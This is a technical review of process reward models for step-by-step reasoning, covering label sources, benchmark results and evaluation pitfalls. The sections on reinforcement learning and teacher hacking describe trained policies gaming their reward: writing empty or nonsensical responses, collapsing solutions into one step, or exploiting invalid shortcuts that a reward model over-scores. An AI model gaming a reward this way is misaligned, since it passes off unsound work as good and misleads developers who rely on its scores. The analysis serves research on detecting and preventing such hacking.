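Best-of-N evaluation that checks only final answers can rank a lax PRM above a stricter one. Suppose a policy generates two solutions to an olympiad problem, one that reaches the right answer through an invalid step and one that reaches a wrong answer through an arithmetic slip. A PRM that detects both errors gives both solutions low scores, so its choice between them is nearly arbitrary. A PRM that detects arithmetic slips but misses invalid arguments always picks the solution with the right answer.

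The Qwen team's students show signs of this effect. The student trained on human labels caught 38.2% of the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The one trained on the judge's labels caught 26.2%, and the one trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels caught 22.2%. Their best-of-8 scores were in the reverse order. Zhang and colleagues call the two trends completely opposite, but a fourth student, trained on the Math-Shepherd data, came last on both tests. It caught only 3.8% of the solutions and scored 64.3% on best-of-8, so being lax doesn't guarantee a good best-of-8 score.

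Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model trained to score whole solutions, selected a correct answer 68.9% of the time in best-of-8, compared with 69.3% for the same team's PRM of equal size. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the error in a solution, the outcome model scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3. The best-of-8 results therefore barely reflected the 39-point difference in locating errors.

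Some PRMs behave much like outcome models. The lowest step score largely determines how a solution ranks, whether a tester multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum, so Zhang and colleagues recorded which step scored lowest. For four of the eleven PRMs they examined, it was the final step in over 40% of responses, with a maximum of 54.6%. In a six-step solution, this would happen by chance about 17% of the time. The team's own released PRMs were close to that, at 17.5% and 18.0%. A low score on the final step can be correct, but such high shares suggest that these four PRMs rely heavily on the stated answer.

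Labels from a stronger model can't explain three of these four cases. The original Math-Shepherd PRM learned from Monte Carlo labels, and two EurusPRM models learned from labels on whole solutions. The label source alone doesn't determine the behaviour either. A Qwen model trained on the same Math-Shepherd data gave its lowest score to the final step in only 9.8% of responses, compared with 44.5% for the original.

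### Subjects outside mathematics

Zeng and colleagues tested PRMs on college-level multiple-choice questions, with solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a weighted majority vote, which weights each solution's answer by the PRM's score for that solution. In law, VersaPRM improved on an ordinary majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for a Qwen mathematics PRM. If these are percentage points, as in the detailed results, the gains amount to about eleven of the 145 law questions for VersaPRM and about two for the Qwen PRM.

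The table shows how many points two mathematics PRMs added to a majority vote over 16 solutions per question.

| Subject | Math-Shepherd | Qwen mathematics PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The gains shrink quickly as subjects involve less calculation. The law figures also don't match the headline comparison, because here Math-Shepherd gains 1.3 and the Qwen PRM gains only 0.35. The headline may come from a test with more solutions per question, or it may name the wrong PRM. VersaPRM has a clear lead in either case.

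That lead isn't evidence that a stronger model's labels are better than human ones. Zeng and colleagues describe the Qwen PRM as trained on PRM800K, so the two PRMs differ in their annotators, subjects and question format. A more controlled test compared two PRMs trained on equal amounts of the new data, one on only the mathematics questions and the other on a random sample of all subjects. The random sample produced a better PRM outside mathematics and a slightly better one within it. Both PRMs were trained on the same question format, so the improvement seems to come from the variety of subjects.

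VersaPRM also gave a small improvement when used to weight law solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the Llama model that labelled VersaPRM's training data. A PRM can thus help a policy stronger than the PRM's annotator, although the test covered only one subject. Like best-of-N, the test checked only final answers, which a policy can more easily get right by luck on multiple-choice questions.

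ThinkPRM-14B outperformed a PRM with numerical output by 8% in physics and 4.5% in programming, but the tests were small. *Process Reward Models That Think* used 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the leads correspond to about seven questions and nine problems. The PRM with numerical output became substantially worse at physics when it had 32 candidates to choose from. This can happen when a PRM gives high scores to some wrong solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

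The released seven-billion-parameter Qwen PRM also struggled to choose between programs, although its annotator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is a general-purpose model that can read and write code. The PRM started from a network specialised in mathematics and learned from the annotator's verdicts on mathematics. Its training data included none of the annotator's knowledge of programming.

### How reinforcement learning finds a reward model's mistakes

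In reinforcement learning, the policy generates solutions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A high score has the same effect on training whether the solution's reasoning is sound or the reward model made a mistake, which makes reward hacking possible.

A standard formula, which Christian and colleagues use for a different purpose, describes where this training leads if it runs to completion:

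π_new(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_start is the probability that the original policy generates solution y to problem x, r is the reward, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The constant β controls how far the new policy can move from the original to increase reward.

Suppose that, on one kind of problem, 20% of a policy's solutions are sound, 79% contain mistakes that the PRM catches, and 1% use an invalid shortcut that the PRM has learned to score highly. The PRM gives sound solutions 0.90, solutions with caught mistakes 0.10, and the shortcut 0.95. The table shows what the policy writes after training.

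| β | Sound | Caught mistakes | Invalid shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 50 | 62% | about 0% | 38% |
| 100 | 12% | about 0% | 88% |

The PRM does far more good than harm when the policy is trained moderately, but with further training the policy abandons sound solutions for a shortcut that it originally took once in a hundred attempts. Its average reward rises throughout. This happens because the PRM scores the shortcut 0.05 higher than sound solutions. If it had scored both at 0.90, the shortcut would never have made up more than 5% of attempts.

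Best-of-N performs a similar search without any training. If the PRM always scores the shortcut highest, best-of-N selects it whenever it appears among the N solutions. When each solution has a 1% chance of using the shortcut, this happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or about 8% for eight solutions and 47% for 64.

Random mistakes do less damage. Suppose a verifier rejects a fraction a of correct solutions and rewards a fraction b of wrong ones, and these rates are the same for every kind of solution. Correct solutions then receive an average reward of 1 − a, and wrong ones b. Common training methods compare each solution with the average for other solutions to the same problem, so only the difference between these two rewards matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that the verifier's errors only multiply the correct signal by 1 − a − b. If a verifier rejects 10% of correct solutions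 and rewards 40% of wrong ones, the signal still pushes the policy in the right direction but is half as strong.

This no longer holds when the verifier's errors depend on the kind of mistake in the solution, as they do when a student has learned its annotator's recurring errors. Suppose the same verifier rewards every unsupported generalisation. Solutions with this mistake then receive an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for correct solutions, so training favours the mistake.

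### Policies trained on step scores and judges' verdicts

The papers that introduced two of the main PRMs trained on a stronger model's labels don't test them in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues list this use as unexplored, and Zeng and colleagues leave it to future work. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that reward hacking research has concentrated on models that score whole responses and that PRMs remain understudied. It also cites a finding that PRMs often rely on superficial consistency between steps.

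Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies on PRM scores, and the policies eventually exploited both the supervised PRM and the more resistant unsupervised one. Some learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM scored highly, and others wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. In a variant where these trivial responses disappeared, the policy put the entire solution into one long step.

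The way developers combine step scores can reward a policy for writing fewer steps. If a PRM gives each sound step 0.95 and the reward is the product, a ten-step solution receives 0.60 and a one-step solution receives 0.95. Even perfect labels wouldn't remove this incentive. Averaging the scores would reduce it, as would splitting the text into steps independently of the policy's layout.

The PRM probably didn't inherit its high scores for empty responses from the annotator either. PRM training sets consist of attempts to solve problems, so the PRM had little basis for scoring an empty response, and any competent annotator would reject one. An easy way to trace a hacked reward is to have the annotator label the responses that exploit it. If the annotator approves them, the PRM may have learned the mistake from the labels. If the annotator rejects them, the mistake originated in the PRM, and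 the annotator can supply labels to correct it.

A judge used directly as the reward can be useful when the developer also checks the answer. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had people examine solutions to 2,500 university-level science and engineering problems and found that 16.98% reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. The team then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with a verifier that rewarded a solution only if its answer matched the reference and its derivation was sound. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised accuracy by 8.29 points on AIME 2024, 9.12 on AIME 2025 and 7.31 on a harder set called Beyond-AIME.

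The answer check limits what a policy can gain from the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier misses an error, the policy gets a reward only when its answer is right, and it would have received that reward without the verifier. A false alarm takes away a reward the policy deserved, so a verifier with a high false-alarm rate could still do harm. The limit doesn't apply when a PRM provides the whole reward or when it is used on proofs, which have no final answer to check.

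Wang and colleagues also report that a verifier's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how much the policy improves, with an R² above 0.92. This supports choosing a more accurate model to label steps. But the verifiers were used directly, so the result doesn't show how much of their advantage a student trained on their labels would keep.

A teacher's probabilities are a riskier reward than its verdicts. In some forms of distillation, the student writes a solution and gets a higher reward if the teacher was likely to write the same text. The preference for wrong solutions that Zhan and colleagues found in mathematics can be stronger in other subjects. On SuperGPQA, a set of specialist knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B preferred the wrong solution on 65.6% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 59.7%. Training on the teacher's probabilities would often push the student towards the wrong answer.

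### When a student exploits its teacher

A PRM can go wrong in a similar way while it is learning from its annotator. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, define teacher hacking as a student becoming more like its teacher while moving away from the truth that the teacher was meant to represent. In symbols, if pₖ is the student after k training steps, p_T the teacher and p* the truth, then as k grows

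distance(pₖ, p_T) falls while distance(pₖ, p*) rises

The ground truth is usually unavailable, so the team treated one language model as an oracle whose outputs are correct by definition. They trained a teacher on samples from the oracle, then trained a student on the teacher. This let them measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs. The distance between student and teacher at first shrank along a smooth mathematical curve, and hacking appeared when training departed from that curve. Hacking did not occur when the teacher or the student generated new responses throughout training. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that data diversity is the key factor, and suggest more varied prompts or a larger fixed set as remedies that need less computation.

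Their students learned to write text, so the result may not carry over to PRMs. The setup is similar, though, because most PRMs learn from a fixed set of labels. A developer could watch for the problem during training by measuring the PRM's agreement with the annotator on new solutions and with a small set of human labels. If agreement with the annotator keeps rising after agreement with the human labels has begun to fall, the PRM is learning the annotator's mistakes.

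Tiapkin and colleagues note that teacher hacking would occur, for example, if a student started out closer to the truth than its teacher. ThinkPRM-14B started out in roughly that position, but its developers had used human labels to filter out the annotator's wrong verdicts, so copying the remaining verdicts was less likely to make it worse. Developers without human labels would not have this protection.

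During reinforcement learning, the annotator can also label the policy's latest solutions, and the developer can update the PRM on those labels. This would correct mistakes that only the PRM makes, such as high scores for empty responses. If the annotator makes the same mistake, the new labels would confirm it.

### Judges related to the annotator

After training a policy, a developer needs to measure whether its reasoning has improved. Human experts are expensive, so the obvious judge is another language model, often the annotator itself or a closely related model. This makes the evaluation circular. If the annotator labels an invalid shortcut as correct, the PRM learns to reward it, the policy learns to use it, and the judge misses the error.

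In the earlier example with β at 50, the trained policy used the shortcut in 38% of its solutions. A judge with the annotator's blind spot would rate nearly all the solutions as sound, though only 62% were. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn of a similar outcome in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), in which policies and evaluators adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

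Li and colleagues measured how the bias depends on the relationship between the teacher and the judge. The scores are for Mistral-7B students judged by models from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relation of the teacher to the judge | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
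| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When the teacher had trained on the judge's outputs, the bias was almost as large as when the teacher and the judge were the same model, so the judge's preferences had passed through the teacher to the student with little loss. An annotator's preferences would also reach a policy through an intermediate model, the PRM, but as scores rather than text, which probably weakens them.

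Mathematics questions showed the least leakage, because a definite answer leaves a judge less room for preference. This result is reassuring for developers who grade only final answers. A judge that grades the quality of an argument has more discretion, and it can also miss errors that it lacks the knowledge to recognize.

Telling the judge about its bias towards its own students doesn't seem to help. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which GPT-4 judged a response by one of its students against a response by another model. They measured how much more often it wrongly favoured its student than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3.

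A judge from another company avoids the family connection, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies still share many errors. Checking final answers doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it can't detect a flawed derivation of a right answer. A small human-labelled sample of the policy's solutions would cover that gap. The sample has to be taken after training, because the shortcut may have been too rare beforehand for anyone to notice.

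Human labels don't guarantee that a benchmark is an independent test if a model chose its solutions. To build the PRIME benchmark, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B check each candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied, because they regarded the rest as too easy. But a model can also give the same wrong verdict eight times, and the filter removes those solutions too. A developer who trained a PRM on gpt-oss-120B's labels and tested it on this benchmark would therefore miss gpt-oss-120B's most consistent mistakes, which are the ones the PRM is most likely to learn.

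## Step labels made without a stronger model

If developers can train an equally good PRM without a stronger annotator, the annotator is only a convenience. Step labels can also come from formal checkers, final answers, a model's own probabilities, or annotators no stronger than the student. These alternatives matter most for the most capable current model, because no stronger model exists to label its errors.

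### Labels from formal checkers

FoVer begins with problems that a program can check. A language model writes a solution in formal notation, and a checker labels each step. Kamoi and colleagues used Z3 to check logic problems and Isabelle to check proofs that proposed answers to grade-school word problems are correct.

Their small example has three premises: A → B (if A, then B), B → C, and A. The question is whether C follows. A model answers in two steps:

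1. From A → B and A, conclude B.
2. From B and A → B, conclude C.

The checker takes the premises that a step cites, adds the opposite of its conclusion, and looks for a way to make everything true at once. If there is none, the step is valid. Since A → B means the same as "not A, or B", the two formulas are

Step 1: (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B

Step 2: B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C

The first formula can't be true, because A and the bracketed term together imply B, which the last term rules out. Step 1 is therefore correct. The second formula is true whenever B is true and C is false, so step 2 is wrong.

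C follows from the premises, but the model cited A → B where it needed B → C. Monte Carlo labelling would probably label this step correct, because continuations from it would reach the right answer. The formal label records whether the inference is valid.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the solutions, which gave 40,000 labelled steps, half of which contained errors. Kamoi and colleagues trained a PRM from each model and tested it on the English solutions in ProcessBench. They measured AUROC, the probability that a PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Training raised AUROC from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen and from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama. Unlike F1, AUROC needs no threshold, so these figures can't be compared with F1 scores.

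The gains in choosing among solutions were smaller. With seven candidates per problem, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen and from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama. On three reasoning puzzles unlike the training data, Llama's average rose from 74.0% to 80.0% and Qwen's from 69.7% to 70.7%. The released 7B Qwen mathematics PRM, trained on a 72B annotator's labels, scored 69.3% on the same puzzles. None of these tests isolates the value of formal labels, because the team did not train a student on a stronger model's labels for the same steps.

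A formal checker can label only steps that can be written in formal notation. Z3 covers only parts of first-order logic, and the team kept the Isabelle problems at grade-school level to simplify the process. A checker also takes its premises as given, so it can confirm that a legal conclusion follows from a statute but not that the statute exists. PRMs missed about two thirds of such knowledge errors in LSR-Ben, and additional formal training data would probably not help them much with these errors.

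Training on formal labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one example, a solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 without harming the answer, but training lowered the Llama PRM's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

### Step scores from final answers

A known final answer is often available where step labels are not. The survey by Zheng and colleagues uses the name "implicit PRMs" for models that infer step scores from this or other indirect evidence. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, derive one from an outcome reward model with a special form. It scores a complete solution y by

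r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of its starting point, and β is a constant. Training raises r for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others.

A language model also assigns a probability to an unfinished solution, so the same formula gives a running score after each step:

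qₜ = β log [π(s₁, …, sₜ) / π_ref(s₁, …, sₜ)]

The score of step t is the change in q, qₜ − qₜ₋₁. Suppose the trained model gives the faulty third step of the algebra solution a probability of 0.02, and the reference model gives it 0.08. With β at 0.05, the step's score is 0.05 × log(0.02/0.08), or about −0.07. The score is negative because training made the step less likely.

The running score has a precise meaning. The ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is the ratio for the steps so far times the ratio for the rest of the solution. Averaged over continuations by the reference model, the second factor is

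Σ π_ref(rest) × π(rest) / π_ref(rest) = Σ π(rest) = 1

so only the ratio for the steps so far remains. Since e^(r/β) equals the full ratio, this gives

qₜ = β log E[e^(r(y)/β)]

where E is the average over complete solutions that the reference model could write from that point. The running score is therefore an average of the possible final scores, weighted towards the high ones. Monte Carlo labelling estimates a similar quantity by writing the continuations out.

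The identity holds for any two language models, even badly trained ones. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's final scores, but either may be inaccurate. It also makes the implicit PRM a value model in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because its scores predict success.

Yuan and colleagues tested their PRMs on MATH problems with three policies and up to 64 candidates. A version trained with DPO selected a correct answer 50.4% of the time on average, while a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels from the same problems and solutions reached 47.8%. A version trained with cross-entropy reached 48.4%, and the Monte Carlo PRM took 38.8 times as much compute to develop. Finding errors is harder for this approach. A PRM from the Eurus series, trained on outcomes with DPO, scores only 35.1 on ProcessBench.

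Yuan and colleagues also trained the DPO version further on Monte Carlo step labels, but this did not improve it. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless in general, since these labels were noisy and another training method might have used them better.

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses final answers more crudely, labeling every step as correct if the final answer is right and as wrong if it isn't. In the algebra solution, this rule would label the two sound opening steps as wrong.

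To limit the damage, the PRM divides its probability among three outputs: right, wrong and a "buffer" for uncertain steps. Training raises the combined probability of right and buffer if the label is "correct", and of wrong and buffer if it is "wrong". The PRM can therefore put a doubtful step in the buffer with little penalty. Training randomly leaves the buffer out of the sum some of the time, which stops the PRM from putting everything there. The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight, because its label is the most reliable.

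On the Math-Shepherd solutions, this PRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for one trained on the Monte Carlo labels for those solutions. The training method seems to explain most of the difference. With 20% of the data, the crude labels produced a PRM that scored 49.1 with the full method, but only 28.5 without the buffer and the extra weight. Nobody seems to have tried the same method with a stronger model's labels. The result may be fragile, since the full method's score fell to 41.7 with 40% of the data before rising to 53.0 with all of it.

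### A judge trained by reinforcement learning

*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps Monte Carlo labels but changes how the student learns from them. The student is a judge that writes an analysis of a step and then a verdict. It trains with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. It has no annotator's analyses to imitate, so it has to develop its own.

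The labels come from 16 continuations per step. One labelling rule counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. Two others also depend on whether the step raised or lowered the success rate. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench for 7B students that started from the same general-purpose Qwen2.5 policy.

| Labelling rule | Verdict only, ordinary training | Written analysis, reinforcement learning |
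|---|---|---|
| Any continuation succeeds | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Success rate combined with its change | 39.7 | 61.9 |
| Ratio of success rates | 35.7 | 60.5 |

With the second rule, a judge trained on the same labels scored 22.2 points higher when it wrote an analysis and learned by reinforcement. A majority vote over eight analyses raised the score to 64.1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which labeled the training data for the Qwen team's PRMs, scores 61.2 as a prompted judge, so the 7B judge matched a model ten times its size without learning from its labels.

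Both changes mattered. With the ratio rule, a judge trained by reinforcement learning without written analyses scored 47.9, as did a judge with written analyses whose training set contained more correct steps than wrong ones. A 1.5B judge trained by reinforcement learning scored 36.2, while one that only imitated a fixed set of its own successful analyses scored 23.1.

These results suggest that many PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels score poorly partly because of the training method. A reasoning judge can already find some errors, and even noisy labels can reward its better analyses more often than its worse ones. But if the labels are consistently wrong about one kind of step, training rewards the judge for making the same mistake.

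Making the labels takes a lot of compute. Labelling solutions to 40,000 problems took 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours, and training took another five days. A stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, played a small part by dividing sample solutions into coherent steps, and the policy learned to do the same. This cut the 7B policy's average solution from 9.9 steps to 6.8, which saved labelling time. The evidence about correctness came only from reference answers.

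### A model's own probabilities

The unsupervised PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues introduced in May 2026 uses neither step labels nor reference answers. Their judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a solution with a "+" after every step before a proposed error and a "−" after the error itself. If pₜ is the probability it gives to "+" after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log(1 − pⱼ) + Σₜ₍ₜ﹤ⱼ₎ log pₜ

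For a solution without errors, the score is the sum of log pₜ over all the steps.

Suppose the judge gives "+" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 to the steps of a three-step solution. The proposal that step 3 is wrong has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.34. The proposal that no step is wrong has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.51, so the judge approves the solution even though it gave the last step a probability of only 0.60.

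Gadetsky and colleagues try to make better use of such doubts by joining about 13 marked solutions into one long text and scoring them together. The judge's probabilities for each solution then also depend on the earlier solutions and their proposed marks. If the earlier marks help the judge recognise an error and the judge's "+" probability for step 3 falls to 0.30, the error becomes the more likely proposal, at 0.60 against 0.26.

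The student starts from the same network as the judge. Reinforcement learning trains it to propose an error position for each solution, with the joint score as the reward. A bonus for continuing to propose different positions keeps it from settling on one too early. After training, the student scores each solution separately, like an ordinary PRM.

Joint scoring created a new problem. When every solution in a batch had the same mark, such as "no error", the judge gave the next identical mark a high probability because it continued the pattern. The team added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of a batch has no error or has its error at the first step.

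| Problems | Judge, F1 | Student, F1 | Judge, errors found | Student, errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 37% | 44% |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 33% | 41% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 22% | 35% |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 19% | 34% |

The paper highlights a gain of up to 15 points, which is the increase in first errors found on Omni-MATH. The largest gain in F1 is about 13 points.

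The judge in this comparison must output "+" or "−" immediately. The same model does much better when it can write an explanation first. In the results that Sun and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averages 52.2 on ProcessBench as a critic with majority voting. The unsupervised student, which was trained from that model, averages 48.4 but takes far less computation to run.

The method also benefits indirectly from human labels. It trains on solutions from PRM800K without their labels, but OpenAI's team had used human labels to select many of those solutions.

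In best-of-8, the unsupervised PRM selected a correct answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a supervised PRM trained from the same network on PRM800K's human labels. The comparison included eight other PRMs, two of them implicit, and all ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so they are hard to tell apart on this test.

The PRMs differed more when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training with the supervised PRM collapsed within 50 iterations, while training with the unsupervised one ran to the end without reward hacking. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training with the unsupervised PRM alone, compared with 43.2% when it was rewarded for correct final answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs failed, the supervised one after about 30 iterations and the unsupervised one after about 100.

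To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues relabelled the PRM800K solutions with the unsupervised PRM and trained another PRM on those labels in the ordinary way. With this PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to write empty responses, but it learned to exploit the reward in another way. The two PRMs trained on PRM800K solutions differed only in their labels, so the labels must have affected how they scored empty responses. Human labellers are unlikely to have approved an empty response, so a PRM can acquire a flaw from its labels without copying a mistake in them.

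### Annotators that are no stronger than the student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. The strong model already represents the task better than the weaker one does, and imperfect labels may be enough to bring that ability out.

In a direct comparison in the ScalePRM experiment, step labels from a stronger annotator added only about two points over labels from the student's own starting model.

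*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applies weak-to-strong training to biology. A typical question in its data is whether knocking down the gene ABCF1 in a liver cell line changes the activity of another gene, ARCN1. Expert labels for the reasoning steps would have been very expensive, so the team labeled each step by majority vote. The votes came from Qwen3-32B under three different prompts and from continuations by three smaller Qwen3 models.

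Their method then estimates how reliable each label is, using two measures. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the votes, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.75 for an even split. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. A step can be high or low on each measure, which gives four groups. The team selects solutions so that all four groups are represented, and can leave the less reliable labels out of the loss.

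Both measures record agreement among the labellers, so a false claim about a gene can still get the highest reliability scores if all six accept it.

The PRM, which started from Qwen3-4B, chose among eight solutions to each question and reached an average F1 of 68.5 on the final answers. Qwen3-32B, the annotator, scored 50.7 when it chose among the solutions itself. When Qwen3-4B was the annotator instead, the PRM scored 68.6. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor and that the size of the annotator matters little.

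That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The labellers saw the reference answer during labelling, and Qwen3-32B presumably did not when it chose among solutions. The PRM may therefore have learned biology that was in the reference answers but that the annotator didn't know. The experiment also tested only final answers, so the results don't show whether the PRM can identify a faulty step.

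Selecting labels saved data. On a cell line the PRM had not trained on, 100,000 selected solutions gave an F1 of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000. But the reliability groups worked less well on a different task, linking genetic variants to disease. With one similarity metric, a PRM trained only on labels rated unreliable on both measures scored higher (89.5) than one trained only on labels rated reliable on both (86.1).

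*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and checks them. A verifier looks for problems in a proof, and a second check, called meta-verification, tests whether those problems are real. The second check matters because a verifier can correctly reject a bad proof for an invented reason. Training rewards the model for finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes a proof.

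As the proofs become harder to check, the system spends more computation on verification and uses the results as new labels for the verifier. According to the paper, this stage needs no human annotation. As with voting, the extra checks can't remove a mistake that the verifier and the meta-verifier both make every time.

### Comparing the label sources

The table compares these methods with labelling by a stronger model. Cost means the cost of producing the labels, except for methods with no separate labelling stage.

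| Label source | Cost | Reach | Accuracy of the step labels | Outside truth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | One reading per solution, more with voting | Any subject the annotator knows well | About 76% of solutions for VersaPRM; people accepted 96% of o1's step labels | None, but reference answers help |
| Formal checker (FoVer) | One model call per usable solution, plus the checker | Steps in formal notation | Exact for the formal step | A correct formal statement of the problem |
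| Final answer alone (implicit PRMs, FreePRM) | Almost none | Problems with a checkable answer | Low if used as step labels | Reference answers |
| Monte Carlo labels (StepWiser) | About 2,700 GPU-hours for 40,000 problems | Problems with a checkable answer | Small models misjudged the first error in over half of solutions in *SCAN* | Reference answers |
| Own probabilities (unsupervised PRM) | No labelling; about 44 GPU-hours of training | Any subject the model can judge | The judge found 19–37% of first errors | None |
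| Weak annotators (DC-W2S) | Three judgments and many continuations per step | Tested only in biology | Not measured | Reference answers |
| Self-checking verifier (DeepSeekMath-V2) | Repeated checks of each proof | Mathematical proofs | No published figure for steps | None for the later labels |

Labelling steps with weak annotators can still take a lot of computation. The biology data contain 4.2 million steps, so if each of the three smaller models wrote eight continuations per step, labelling took about 100 million continuations.

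Among the 7B PRMs from 2025, those trained on a stronger model's labels scored highest on ProcessBench. ActPRM reached 75.0 and the released Qwen PRM 73.5, compared with 61.9 for StepWiser. Part of that gap may come from the starting models, because the Qwen PRM was trained from a mathematics model and StepWiser from a general one. The 4B PRM that reached 85.2 in September 2026 was trained, according to its paper's title, with reinforcement learning on outcomes alone. For mathematics problems with known answers, a stronger annotator no longer seems necessary for a high score.

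In law and history, by contrast, formal checkers can't verify most claims, and many questions have no single correct answer to compare with. A stronger model can at least label steps by reading the argument, and VersaPRM's results in law suggest that these labels are useful.

### Labels for the strongest model

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to find its errors. Human evaluators may themselves need help from models when a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey of training beyond human supervision.

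The strongest model can label solutions by weaker models, and the resulting PRM can then be used on the strongest model's own solutions. This depends on the strong and weak models making similar mistakes. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught errors by the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 more often than errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a strong policy's subtle mistakes may differ from those in the training data.

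Monte Carlo labelling misses more errors as the policy gets better at recovering from them. When the policy almost always reaches the right answer, the labels contain little information about its reasoning. The method also needs a reference answer, which unsolved research problems don't have.

A model of any ability can be trained on its own probabilities, but this can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If the judge gives an invalid argument a high probability of "+" in every context, joint scoring will reward the student for accepting it. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that correlated errors become a greater risk as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

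A formal checker applies the same rules however capable the policy is. The strongest model may also be the best at writing its arguments in formal notation, so a checker could label a larger share of its mathematics as the model improves. A person still needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.
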